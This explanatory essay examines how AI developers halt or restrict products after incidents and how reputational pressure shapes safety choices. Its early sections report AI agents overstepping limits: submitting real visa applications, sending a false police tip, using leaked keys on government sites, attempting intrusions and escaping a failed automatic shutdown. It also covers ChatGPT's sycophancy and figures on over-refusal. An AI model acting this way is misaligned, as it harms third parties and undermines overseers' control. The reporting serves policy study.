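To stop jobs faster, OpenAI built a central system that connects every research task in which a model produces output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and is designed to stop the models if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September, the run continued for up to 2 hours and 48 minutes after the incident began, including up to 150 minutes after staff acknowledged the alert. If staff had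 ordered a stop when they acknowledged it, the system could have cut the total to under 19 minutes.

Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that it used about 20% as much as generating the model output it checked. The company said it would not charge customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

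### Anthropic suspends internet access

In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a similar halt, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 9 October, the company disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

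Some of these actions happened before or during the month Anthropic defended its safeguards. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department did not process any of them.

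In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. But a false tip could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and the police could not assess that risk until they knew about the tip. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal.

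The suspension removed the most direct way for a test to affect a real website, while other training and evaluation could continue. Anthropic did not publish a test that had to be passed before the connection was restored. In its announcement, Anthropic also did not identify who made the decision.

The White House's new task force on advanced AI responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. A week after Anthropic's disclosure, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommended that developers verify and strengthen containment before resuming an agent's activity, notify the government, and share information publicly. "Super intelligence" is the US government's term here for highly capable AI. The recommendations are voluntary.

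### How far publicity caused the halts

The dates give some indication of whether the companies acted before they faced public criticism.

| Halt | When the company found the problem | When work stopped | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of OpenAI's long-running model | Not published | Several weeks or more before 20 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI's hacking tests | First signs in late May, security alert on 19 July | From 19 July | OpenAI's role: 21 July |
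| OpenAI's two-week training pause | 19–20 July | Probably by 4 August | 18 August |
| Some work on Astra | 6 August | 7 August | 7 August |
| OpenAI's September pause | 20 September | One run on 20 September; start of the wider pause unclear | 25–26 September |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not published | Not published | 28 September |
| Internet access for Anthropic's tests | Not published | By 9 October | 9 October |

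OpenAI halted staff access to its long-running model without pressure from any public campaign. It also began stopping the hacking tests before it had linked them to the breach at Hugging Face, so publicity about the breach can't easily explain its first response. These cases are the best evidence that an internal safety finding can be enough to prompt a pause.

The Astra slowdown had a similar trigger, since OpenAI acted under an existing rule the morning after its assessment. But "cannot rule out" leaves some room for judgement, and two weeks after admitting the Hugging Face attack, executives had good reason to be cautious about another dangerous model.

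Publicity could have played a larger part in the two-week training pause. OpenAI says it needed time to improve its security after the attack, and it carried out work that fits this explanation. Forkast instead attributes the August halt, which it says had a concrete cost, to accumulated pressure on the company. Both accounts may be right, because the attack exposed the weakness and also caused the pressure.

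*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after disclosing other incidents on Friday 25 September. Its agents had used developer keys they found online to collect government data, and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, separately reported an apparent attempt by OpenAI's agents to break into an Education Department website.

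If OpenAI decided on the wider pause that Friday, it had let other training run for five days after discovering the failed shutdown, and the disclosures could have influenced its decision. If the wider pause began on 20 September, as the company's later account suggests, publicity is a much weaker explanation. OpenAI's incident report says only that the company made the decision after stopping the affected run. Either way, OpenAI stopped that run before the public knew about it.

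Condon reports that lawmakers and technical experts wanted developers to slow down, and the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack. But President Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI may have wanted to avoid new laws, but the White House had not demanded that it stop training.

Staff concern is also hard to separate from the test results that caused it. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". His remark confirms that worries about the models reached the company's leadership, but not that employees forced any particular pause.

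A company short of computing power might lose less by pausing a model, because it can use the idle chips for something else. OpenAI did not give this as a reason in August. It said the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't say how many chips stood idle or whether it used them to serve customers. The 20% overhead of monitoring suggests that safety work competes with research for computing power, but it is weaker evidence that the shortage caused a halt.

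Sceptics have a stronger argument about how long the companies will keep pausing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questions whether OpenAI's restraint will survive commercial pressure, and notes that Anthropic withdrew a similar pledge in February because rivals might continue while it paused. OpenAI stated what evidence it wanted, then resumed its largest run about seven weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face began. It did not publish enough of that evidence for outsiders to tell whether it had been patient or simply had new safeguards ready.

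OpenAI also controls when it discloses incidents, which adds to the doubt. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI kept another incident quiet while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. An agent also bypassed restrictions on an Australian health statistics site in June, but TechSpot reports that the authorities learned of it only in September. A timetable built from OpenAI's announcements can leave out incidents the company has not yet chosen to announce.

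### Compared with halts over offensive output

Users can often recognise an offensive answer and share a screenshot within seconds, but the failures behind the 2026 training pauses were mostly sequences of actions on computers that outsiders could not see. Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers incidents in which an AI system takes significant uninstructed actions that undermine an operator's controls. This definition would exclude Tay's repetition of insults but might include an agent that entered the wrong computer, even if its language was polite.

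A company can usually contain offensive output by removing a feature or chatbot. Pausing development stops work on creating or testing a future model, and people can keep using the current one. When OpenAI paused training in September, it did not have to shut down ChatGPT. Customers may notice the effect only later, if a release is late or never comes.

The training pauses were also shorter than the best-known product suspensions. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and most work on its strongest models for up to 11 days in September. Google took six months to let Gemini generate pictures of people again, and Scatter Lab took 21 months to bring back Luda. A developer can restart training once its own staff are satisfied, without having to persuade the public to try the product again. It also loses research time every day it waits, which encourages a quick repair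 but could lead it to accept weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

Outsiders can check a repaired chatbot by repeating the prompts that made it fail, but to check a model in development they usually need the company's permission and data. METR thanked OpenAI for sharing broader datasets about the Hugging Face attack and said the data greatly strengthened its report. In November, OpenAI brought in METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as on-site assessors, with procedures for settling disputes and publishing findings. This is an improvement, although OpenAI still has to agree on what they can examine.

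Sometimes an agent leaves evidence outside the company. Hugging Face found the intrusion into its systems, and Transluce reported the attempt on the Education Department site before OpenAI had confirmed it. OpenAI's long-running model posted its contest entry publicly on GitHub, and other contestants used the method before the company could withdraw the entry. People who run websites may therefore discover failures that ordinary chatbot users could not have seen.

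The law does not reliably lead to an independent investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials decided the Hugging Face attack did not meet their reporting threshold. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but the EU's reporting rules did not require an outside inquiry. GovAI argues that the voluntary investigations produced useful lessons but left important questions open.

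### Models that may never be released

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies doubted their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

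We don't know how many people "many" refers to, and those worried enough to speak to a reporter may not represent their colleagues. Their concerns still deserve attention because they have seen models that the public can't test, and because the year's incidents support those concerns. An internal research model led the attack on Hugging Face, and another escaped in September after OpenAI had announced stronger protections.

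Keeping a model away from customers reduces the danger of misuse, because criminals can't ask it to plan a cyberattack unless they steal it or gain access through the company. But in its account of Astra, OpenAI distinguishes misuse by people from unauthorised actions by the model, which are a danger during both development and public use. OpenAI even believes the protections on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened in an internal test with reduced safeguards.

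Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases. Under either response, the companies could continue training while they decide what to release. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. If staff believe a model could escape while they test it, cancelling its launch would not remove that risk. They would also have to restrict its access to company systems or stop running it.

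## How reputational pressure changes what developers do

A developer that keeps a troublesome model in-house avoids the public embarrassment that followed Tay and Gemini. What it will give up to avoid a scandal depends on how much harm it expects the scandal to do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost tens of billions of dollars in market value within days of the Gemini controversy, but Grok gained users and government contracts through a year of scandals.

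### What investors did after Gemini

Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people on Thursday 22 February 2024. The following Monday, Alphabet's shares fell 4.5% to $138.75, their second-steepest daily loss in a year, erasing around $90 billion in market value, according to Greek Reporter (2024). Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* measured from the pause and reported a fall of 5.4%, or $96.9 billion. Another Fox Business article, *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal*, gave a lower figure, probably because it covered different days.

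The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost only 0.3% over the period that Fox Business measured. Subtracting that leaves a fall of about 5.1%, or $92 billion, that general market conditions can't explain. But investors may have been reacting to more than the offence the pictures caused. Nairametrics (2024) reported speculation that biased or invented answers could weaken Google's position in online search, where Microsoft was becoming a stronger competitor.

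The same doubt applies to Google's loss of over $100 billion in market value in February 2023, when an advertisement for its chatbot Bard misstated which telescope first photographed a planet outside the solar system. ForkLog reports that experts also blamed a presentation in Paris that had disappointed investors. Microsoft's shares rose 3% shortly afterwards, which suggests that some investors thought Google was falling behind Microsoft in AI.

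Neither fall in Alphabet's share price took cash out of Google's accounts, and neither lasted. Fox Business later displayed a price of $323.10, more than twice the price on the Monday after the Gemini pause. The shares might have risen further without the scandal, so the recovery doesn't prove that it did no damage, but it does show that any damage was small compared with everything else that affected the company's value.

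### What studies of many companies found

Researchers use event studies to look for patterns across companies. They estimate how a share price would have moved without the event, usually from the wider market, and attribute the difference to the event. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced company value. Small firms lost a larger percentage of their value than big ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Inaccuracy reduced value the most, followed by safety failures, privacy breaches and unfair treatment. If that ranking holds for chatbots, false answers would reduce a company's value more than prejudiced ones.

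*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a much larger average loss of 21% at five American companies. With so few companies, one bank in serious trouble for other reasons could account for much of the average. Event studies can mislead even with larger samples. In research on cyberattacks, apparent losses have stopped being statistically significant once analysts corrected for biases in the method.

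Investors may also react before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied share prices around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which drew attention to AI's dangers as well as its promise. They grouped companies by their existing ratings for environmental, social and governance practices, and allowed for how much each company stood to gain from AI. Over about two weeks, shares in the lowest-rated fifth of companies returned 2.9 percentage points less than expected, while those in the highest-rated fifth returned about one point more. The difference was greatest among companies highly exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most.

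Ceccarelli and Wang explain this with a model in which the probability of a costly incident is p₀ + ηz(1 − s)². Here z is how heavily a company uses AI and s is how well it manages social risks, both on a scale from 0 to 1, while p₀ and η are constants. Because the model squares 1 − s, companies that manage social risks poorly gain most from improving. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the squared term from 0.64 to 0.36, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 cuts the term from 0.04 to 0. The share prices fit this pattern, since the lowest-rated fifth of companies did clearly worse than the middle fifth and the better-rated groups differed little.

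However, Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology companies, so their results cover businesses that use AI, not the developers who make it. The penalty was also temporary for investors who kept their shares. Over 2023 and 2024, a portfolio that bought low-rated companies with high AI exposure and bet against high-rated ones gained about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as investors' reward for bearing a risk of disaster. A chief executive could equally read it as evidence that poor management of social risks did the share price no lasting harm.

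*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) grouped 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles by the type of AI risk they described and found that only some types were linked to differences in share returns. Mondaq reports that reputational damage is the AI risk S&P 500 companies cite most often, with 38% citing it.

### Whether one failure lowers trust in other systems

A scandal may harm companies that had nothing to do with it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, mostly about AI in government services such as unemployment benefits. People were more inclined to expect failure from a second algorithm after learning that one had failed than from a second official after learning that one had failed.

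Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as outsiders and tend to see outsiders as alike. They asked 300 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they belonged to the same group as various officials and algorithms. The average rating was 5.34 for the officials and 1.86 for the algorithms.

Moral judgements can spread in a similar way. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work so that it could blame the damage for its missed deadlines. In a study of 720 people, the story lowered opinions of assistants in general, and whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human made no significant difference. In another study, of 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants judged all AIs or all humans instead of assistants.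 Reading about an AI lowered people's opinions of AIs in general, but reading about a human did not lower their opinions of humanity.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research that found a "one bad apple" effect, in which using one poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. But research summarised by the American Marketing Association (2021) showed that people forgive a brand more readily when an algorithm makes a harmful mistake than when an employee does.

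These findings are compatible, because someone might blame Google less for an offensive picture if a machine drew it, and still trust other companies' machines less because of the picture. If so, the company that caused the scandal escapes part of the harm, and its competitors suffer some of it. A company that considers only its own losses will then spend too little on prevention. The experiments are weak evidence about actual markets, though, because most asked people to react to short written stories. Someone who gives a chatbot a low score in a survey may keep using it because it is convenient.

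### Grok's users and contracts

Grok's user share grew quickly in the same year that it generated praise for Hitler and altered photographs to undress people. It rose from 1.6% of daily US chatbot app users in January 2025 to 15.2% in January 2026, behind only ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Apptopia data cited by Kantrowitz (2026). Gemini's share also rose, from 14.7% to 25.2% (Fortune, 2026), so the failure of its image feature in 2024 did not stop people from adopting it later.

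Kantrowitz found that downloads of Grok surged at the start of 2026, just as news broke that it would undress people on request. The timing suggests that the coverage advertised the feature, and some people presumably downloaded the app to use it, but we don't know how many. Over the whole year, Grok also had new versions and constant promotion on X, and it started with a small market share, which made rapid growth easier. We also don't know how many more users it would have had without the scandals.

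The effect on government contracts was mixed. xAI announced a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million on 14 July 2025, six days after Grok called itself "MechaHitler" (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). The department had probably negotiated most of the contract before the scandal, but it did not withdraw.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products for other federal agencies, seems to have hesitated to buy from xAI after Grok's antisemitic posts. Wired cited two sources who believed that a planned deal had fallen through because of the posts, FedScoop reported. The agency replied that it treated all companies equally, and weeks later it signed an agreement with xAI. An official told FedScoop that the agency's AI safety team had first analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4 and tried to reproduce the reported problems. The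 scandal may therefore have delayed the contract and led a large customer to test the product.

Legal costs can last longer than bad publicity. SpaceX disclosed to investors risks of more than €460 million from Grok's sexualised images, more than twice the maximum value of the Pentagon contract.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Fear of a scandal can also keep a product from being released. Google announced LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021. For the next year and a half, it let the public try the model only in a limited test app. A few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told employees that the company was moving more cautiously because wrong answers would damage its reputation more than a small startup's. He also said that such models made things up, a particular problem for a company that people relied on for facts.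 Google may have had other reasons, such as protecting the advertising income from its search engine.

Google abandoned its caution under competitive pressure. It announced Bard on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain in March. A year later, Gemini's image feature failed publicly. Fortune (2024) reported at the time that investors were pushing companies like Google to release generative AI quickly, and that Google's early lead over OpenAI seemed to have disappeared.

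A competitor's arrival can change a company's decision about whether to release a product without making the product any safer. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a chatbot with a 10% chance of causing a scandal that would cost the company 2% of its value. The expected loss from releasing it is $2 billion (0.1 × 0.02 × $1 trillion). If the company expects to gain $1.5 billion from the release, it does better to wait.

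A newcomer worth $10 billion has the same chatbot and expects the same gain from releasing it. A scandal would cost it 20% of its value, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that small companies suffer larger percentage falls. That is only $2 billion, so with a 10% chance of scandal the expected loss is $200 million. This is less than the expected gain, so the newcomer releases the chatbot. The large company now expects to lose $3 billion in business if it keeps waiting, but only $500 million on balance if it releases its own chatbot.

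### Visible offence and hidden defects

Reputational pressure can also lead a company to test for the wrong thing. Suppose a developer is about to release a model with two possible faults. The model might insult a group of people in a way that anyone can screenshot. It might also put subtle security flaws into the software it writes, which criminals could exploit for years before anyone traced the flaws to the model. The numbers in this table are invented.

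| | Visible offence | Hidden defect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 20% | 5% |
| Cost to the firm if it happens | $500 million | $200 million, a tenth of the harm |
| Harm to society if it happens | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Firm's expected loss | $100 million | $10 million |
| Society's expected loss | $10 million | $100 million |

Suppose that spending an extra $20 million on testing for either fault would halve the chance of that fault. Testing for offence would save the firm $50 million, so it is worth paying for. Testing for the hidden defect would save the firm only $5 million, so a firm that considers only its own losses won't pay for it. Society would save $5 million from testing for offence and $50 million from testing for the hidden defect, so the firm can spend heavily on safety and still not test for the fault that is more dangerous to society.

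Liability changes the decision by making the firm pay for more of the harm. The test for the hidden defect saves the firm $50 million times the share of the harm it pays for, so the test is worth paying $20 million for once that share exceeds 40%. A firm that can afford only one test would still choose the test for offence unless it had to pay for all the harm. Liability works only if victims can trace their losses to the model and the firm has enough money to compensate them.

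An audit can reduce harm even if the firm has no financial reason to look for the defect. If a law required independent auditors to test for it, and they caught half of such defects before release, society's expected loss would fall by $50 million. Publishing the results adds reputational pressure. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public.

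Mandatory disclosure can make a hidden problem as embarrassing as a visible one. Another study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But the rules for AI are weaker, because US companies have to tell investors only about risks that matter financially. Allmendinger and colleagues counted the incidents that companies reported themselves, and also checked whether filings mentioned each incident's type of risk, either before the incident or in the next filing after it.

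The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Companies have recently become much more open about insults and discrimination that affect whole groups. Their filings omitted this type of risk in 85% of incidents before 2024 but in only 3% since then. They still omitted 96% of the harms to society at large in that later period.

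As in the invented example, companies began to mention offence to groups, which can lose them customers and bring lawsuits, but still omitted harms for which no particular person can sue. The comparison is limited, since a filing doesn't show what a company tests. The filings also covered most technical failures, including some that ordinary users would never notice. And a visible offence can do far more harm than the example assumes. When Grok publicly posted images it had edited to undress real people, the images that embarrassed xAI also did serious harm to the people in them, and public criticism was aimed at that harm.

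### Side effects of avoiding scandal

A company that fears bad publicity from a single screenshot may accept thousands of needless refusals, because a polite refusal rarely becomes news. Developers now measure over-refusal. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that filters designed to stop people getting help with weapons had increased refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points. A newer version, described in January 2026, had a refusal rate of 0.05%. On a service with 100 million requests a day, the old filters would add about 380,000 refusals a day, while the newer version would refuse about 50,000 requests.

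Anthropic built these filters to prevent attacks, and they don't measure how often fear of embarrassment makes a model refuse. But they show that developers can reduce over-refusal without removing a safeguard. Companies also have a commercial reason to do so. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it advertised 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than the previous model. Another reason is that refusals can add to a controversy, as Gemini's refusals to draw white people did.

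Fear of criticism can also make companies say less. A detailed account of a failure gives journalists and lawyers evidence that they might not have found themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 845 incidents involving a type of risk that the company had already disclosed. After 88% of them, the company left the relevant passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk. Meta, for example, added AI agents to a list of possible dangers without acknowledging that one of those dangers had already occurred. The researchers don't know why companies made these choices. Lawyers may have advised caution, and a single incident may not matter to investors in a company of Meta's size.

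Outside testers can lose access too. After Meta removed the Galactica demo, ordinary users could no longer test the model and publish the results. Meta had also required BlenderBot 3's users to agree not to provoke it, although testers find many of a chatbot's faults by provoking it. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who test their systems in good faith, because some feared losing their accounts or being sued. Rules against misuse also stop people with bad intentions, so the letter doesn't prove that companies wrote them to avoid embarrassment. But a company that can suspend its critics' accounts has a conflict of interest when it decides who is misusing its product.

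Political pressure makes the choice harder because it comes from opposite sides, with critics faulting Google for adjusting its model too much and xAI for restraining its model too little. During the Gemini controversy, Musk called Google's chatbot "woke" and "racist", as Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. In September 2025, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, questioned the Pentagon's contract with xAI because of Grok's antisemitic posts and false statements. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), from her office, adds that Musk had marketed Grok as "unfiltered".

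A developer can't satisfy all of these critics by making a chatbot more cautious, because some of them object to the caution. It may instead listen to whoever has the most power over its business. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order gives companies a financial reason to remove political bias, but also to guess what the current administration considers biased. Adjusting a model to please one side can be dangerous. When xAI's Grok began to praise Hitler that same month, people initially suspected the instructions that xAI had rewritten after Musk's complaints.

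### Whether scandals make AI safer

People who welcome public pressure argue that it disciplines careless companies. Their best evidence is cases where a company changed a product after outsiders intervened. Allmendinger and colleagues describe three, and attribute the changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI.

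Critics can reply that two of these cases involved more than a bad reputation, since Cruise was dealing with an injury on a public road and Meta with a very expensive lawsuit. When Grok faced mainly criticism in July 2025, its developer promised to block hate speech, but the chatbot produced more of it eight months later. Grok's growth suggests that notoriety is a weak punishment for a company whose customers like its lack of restraint. The GSA's tests are evidence to the contrary. A scandal gives large customers a reason to look more closely, and few companies can ignore all of them.

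Supporters of public pressure also believe it gets companies used to halting products. A company that has withdrawn a chatbot knows who can authorise a halt, how long it takes and whether customers come back. Google paused Gemini's image generation within a day of admitting the problem, and its business survived. Managers who saw this may be less afraid to stop something more dangerous.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has compared companies that went through a scandal with similar companies that did not. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed security failures and internal findings about its models, so they don't show that earlier embarrassment had taught it to stop. Skills learned from handling one kind of incident may not carry over to another. OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic version of ChatGPT in about 24 hours in 2025, but its automatic shutdown failed when a research model escaped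 in September 2026.

Critics of public pressure argue that it rewards companies for being inoffensive and neglects greater dangers. The gap in company filings supports them, as do narrow repairs such as a list of banned words. Song and colleagues' ranking is evidence against the simplest version of this view. If investors punish inaccurate and unsafe products more than unfair ones, financial pressure is not a response only to offence. However, an event study can include only failures that became public, so it leaves out defects that nobody has noticed.

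Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a different concern in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release. *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* defines alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. Christiano wants to solve it mainly because he puts the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%. Companies use the same techniques to make chatbots polite. He worried that if companies presented extremely cautious products as alignment's great successes, frustrated users would come to think that alignment meant "making AI systems inoffensive" and might then oppose the work meant to prevent a catastrophe.

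He wanted to influence whether developers release a system with a significant risk of killing everyone. He did not accuse any company of making the wrong choices about offensive content. He thought alignment lets developers choose whether a model writes sexual material or discusses politics, and that customers and lawmakers can argue about what the choice should be.

Some replies to his essay suggest that the confusion was real. One reader complained that alignment had turned into forcing AI to express the correct politics. Another said users were angry when Stability AI, which makes image generators, removed sexual pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. This reader knew of at least one person who had bought a machine with four expensive AI chips to retrain the model. If many people reacted that way, caution at one company would put more models beyond any company's control,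 but one purchase and a rumour of another aren't enough to show that many did.

Another reader doubted there would be a backlash if customers could choose among many AI systems, since people who disliked one company's restrictions could go elsewhere. The reader saw a danger only if a few large companies all made similarly cautious products, in which case people would have good reason to worry about those companies' power. Christiano agreed that the backlash would be worse if every product had the same restrictions, but he still expected some anger in a competitive market because people get upset about politics even when it doesn't affect their own lives. Another suggestion was that OpenAI should tell users prominently that ChatGPT reflected the choices of the people it had hired to rate answers, so that users would be angry at the company.

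In a reply meant to add to Christiano's essay rather than dispute it, the AI researcher Stephen Casper accepted the warning about a backlash but rejected the idea that work on present-day harms is separate from work on existential risk. OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy in 2025 supports his view. Training had made ChatGPT flatter users in a way its designers did not want, which fits Christiano's own definition of an alignment failure, even though the flattery could look like just bad manners.
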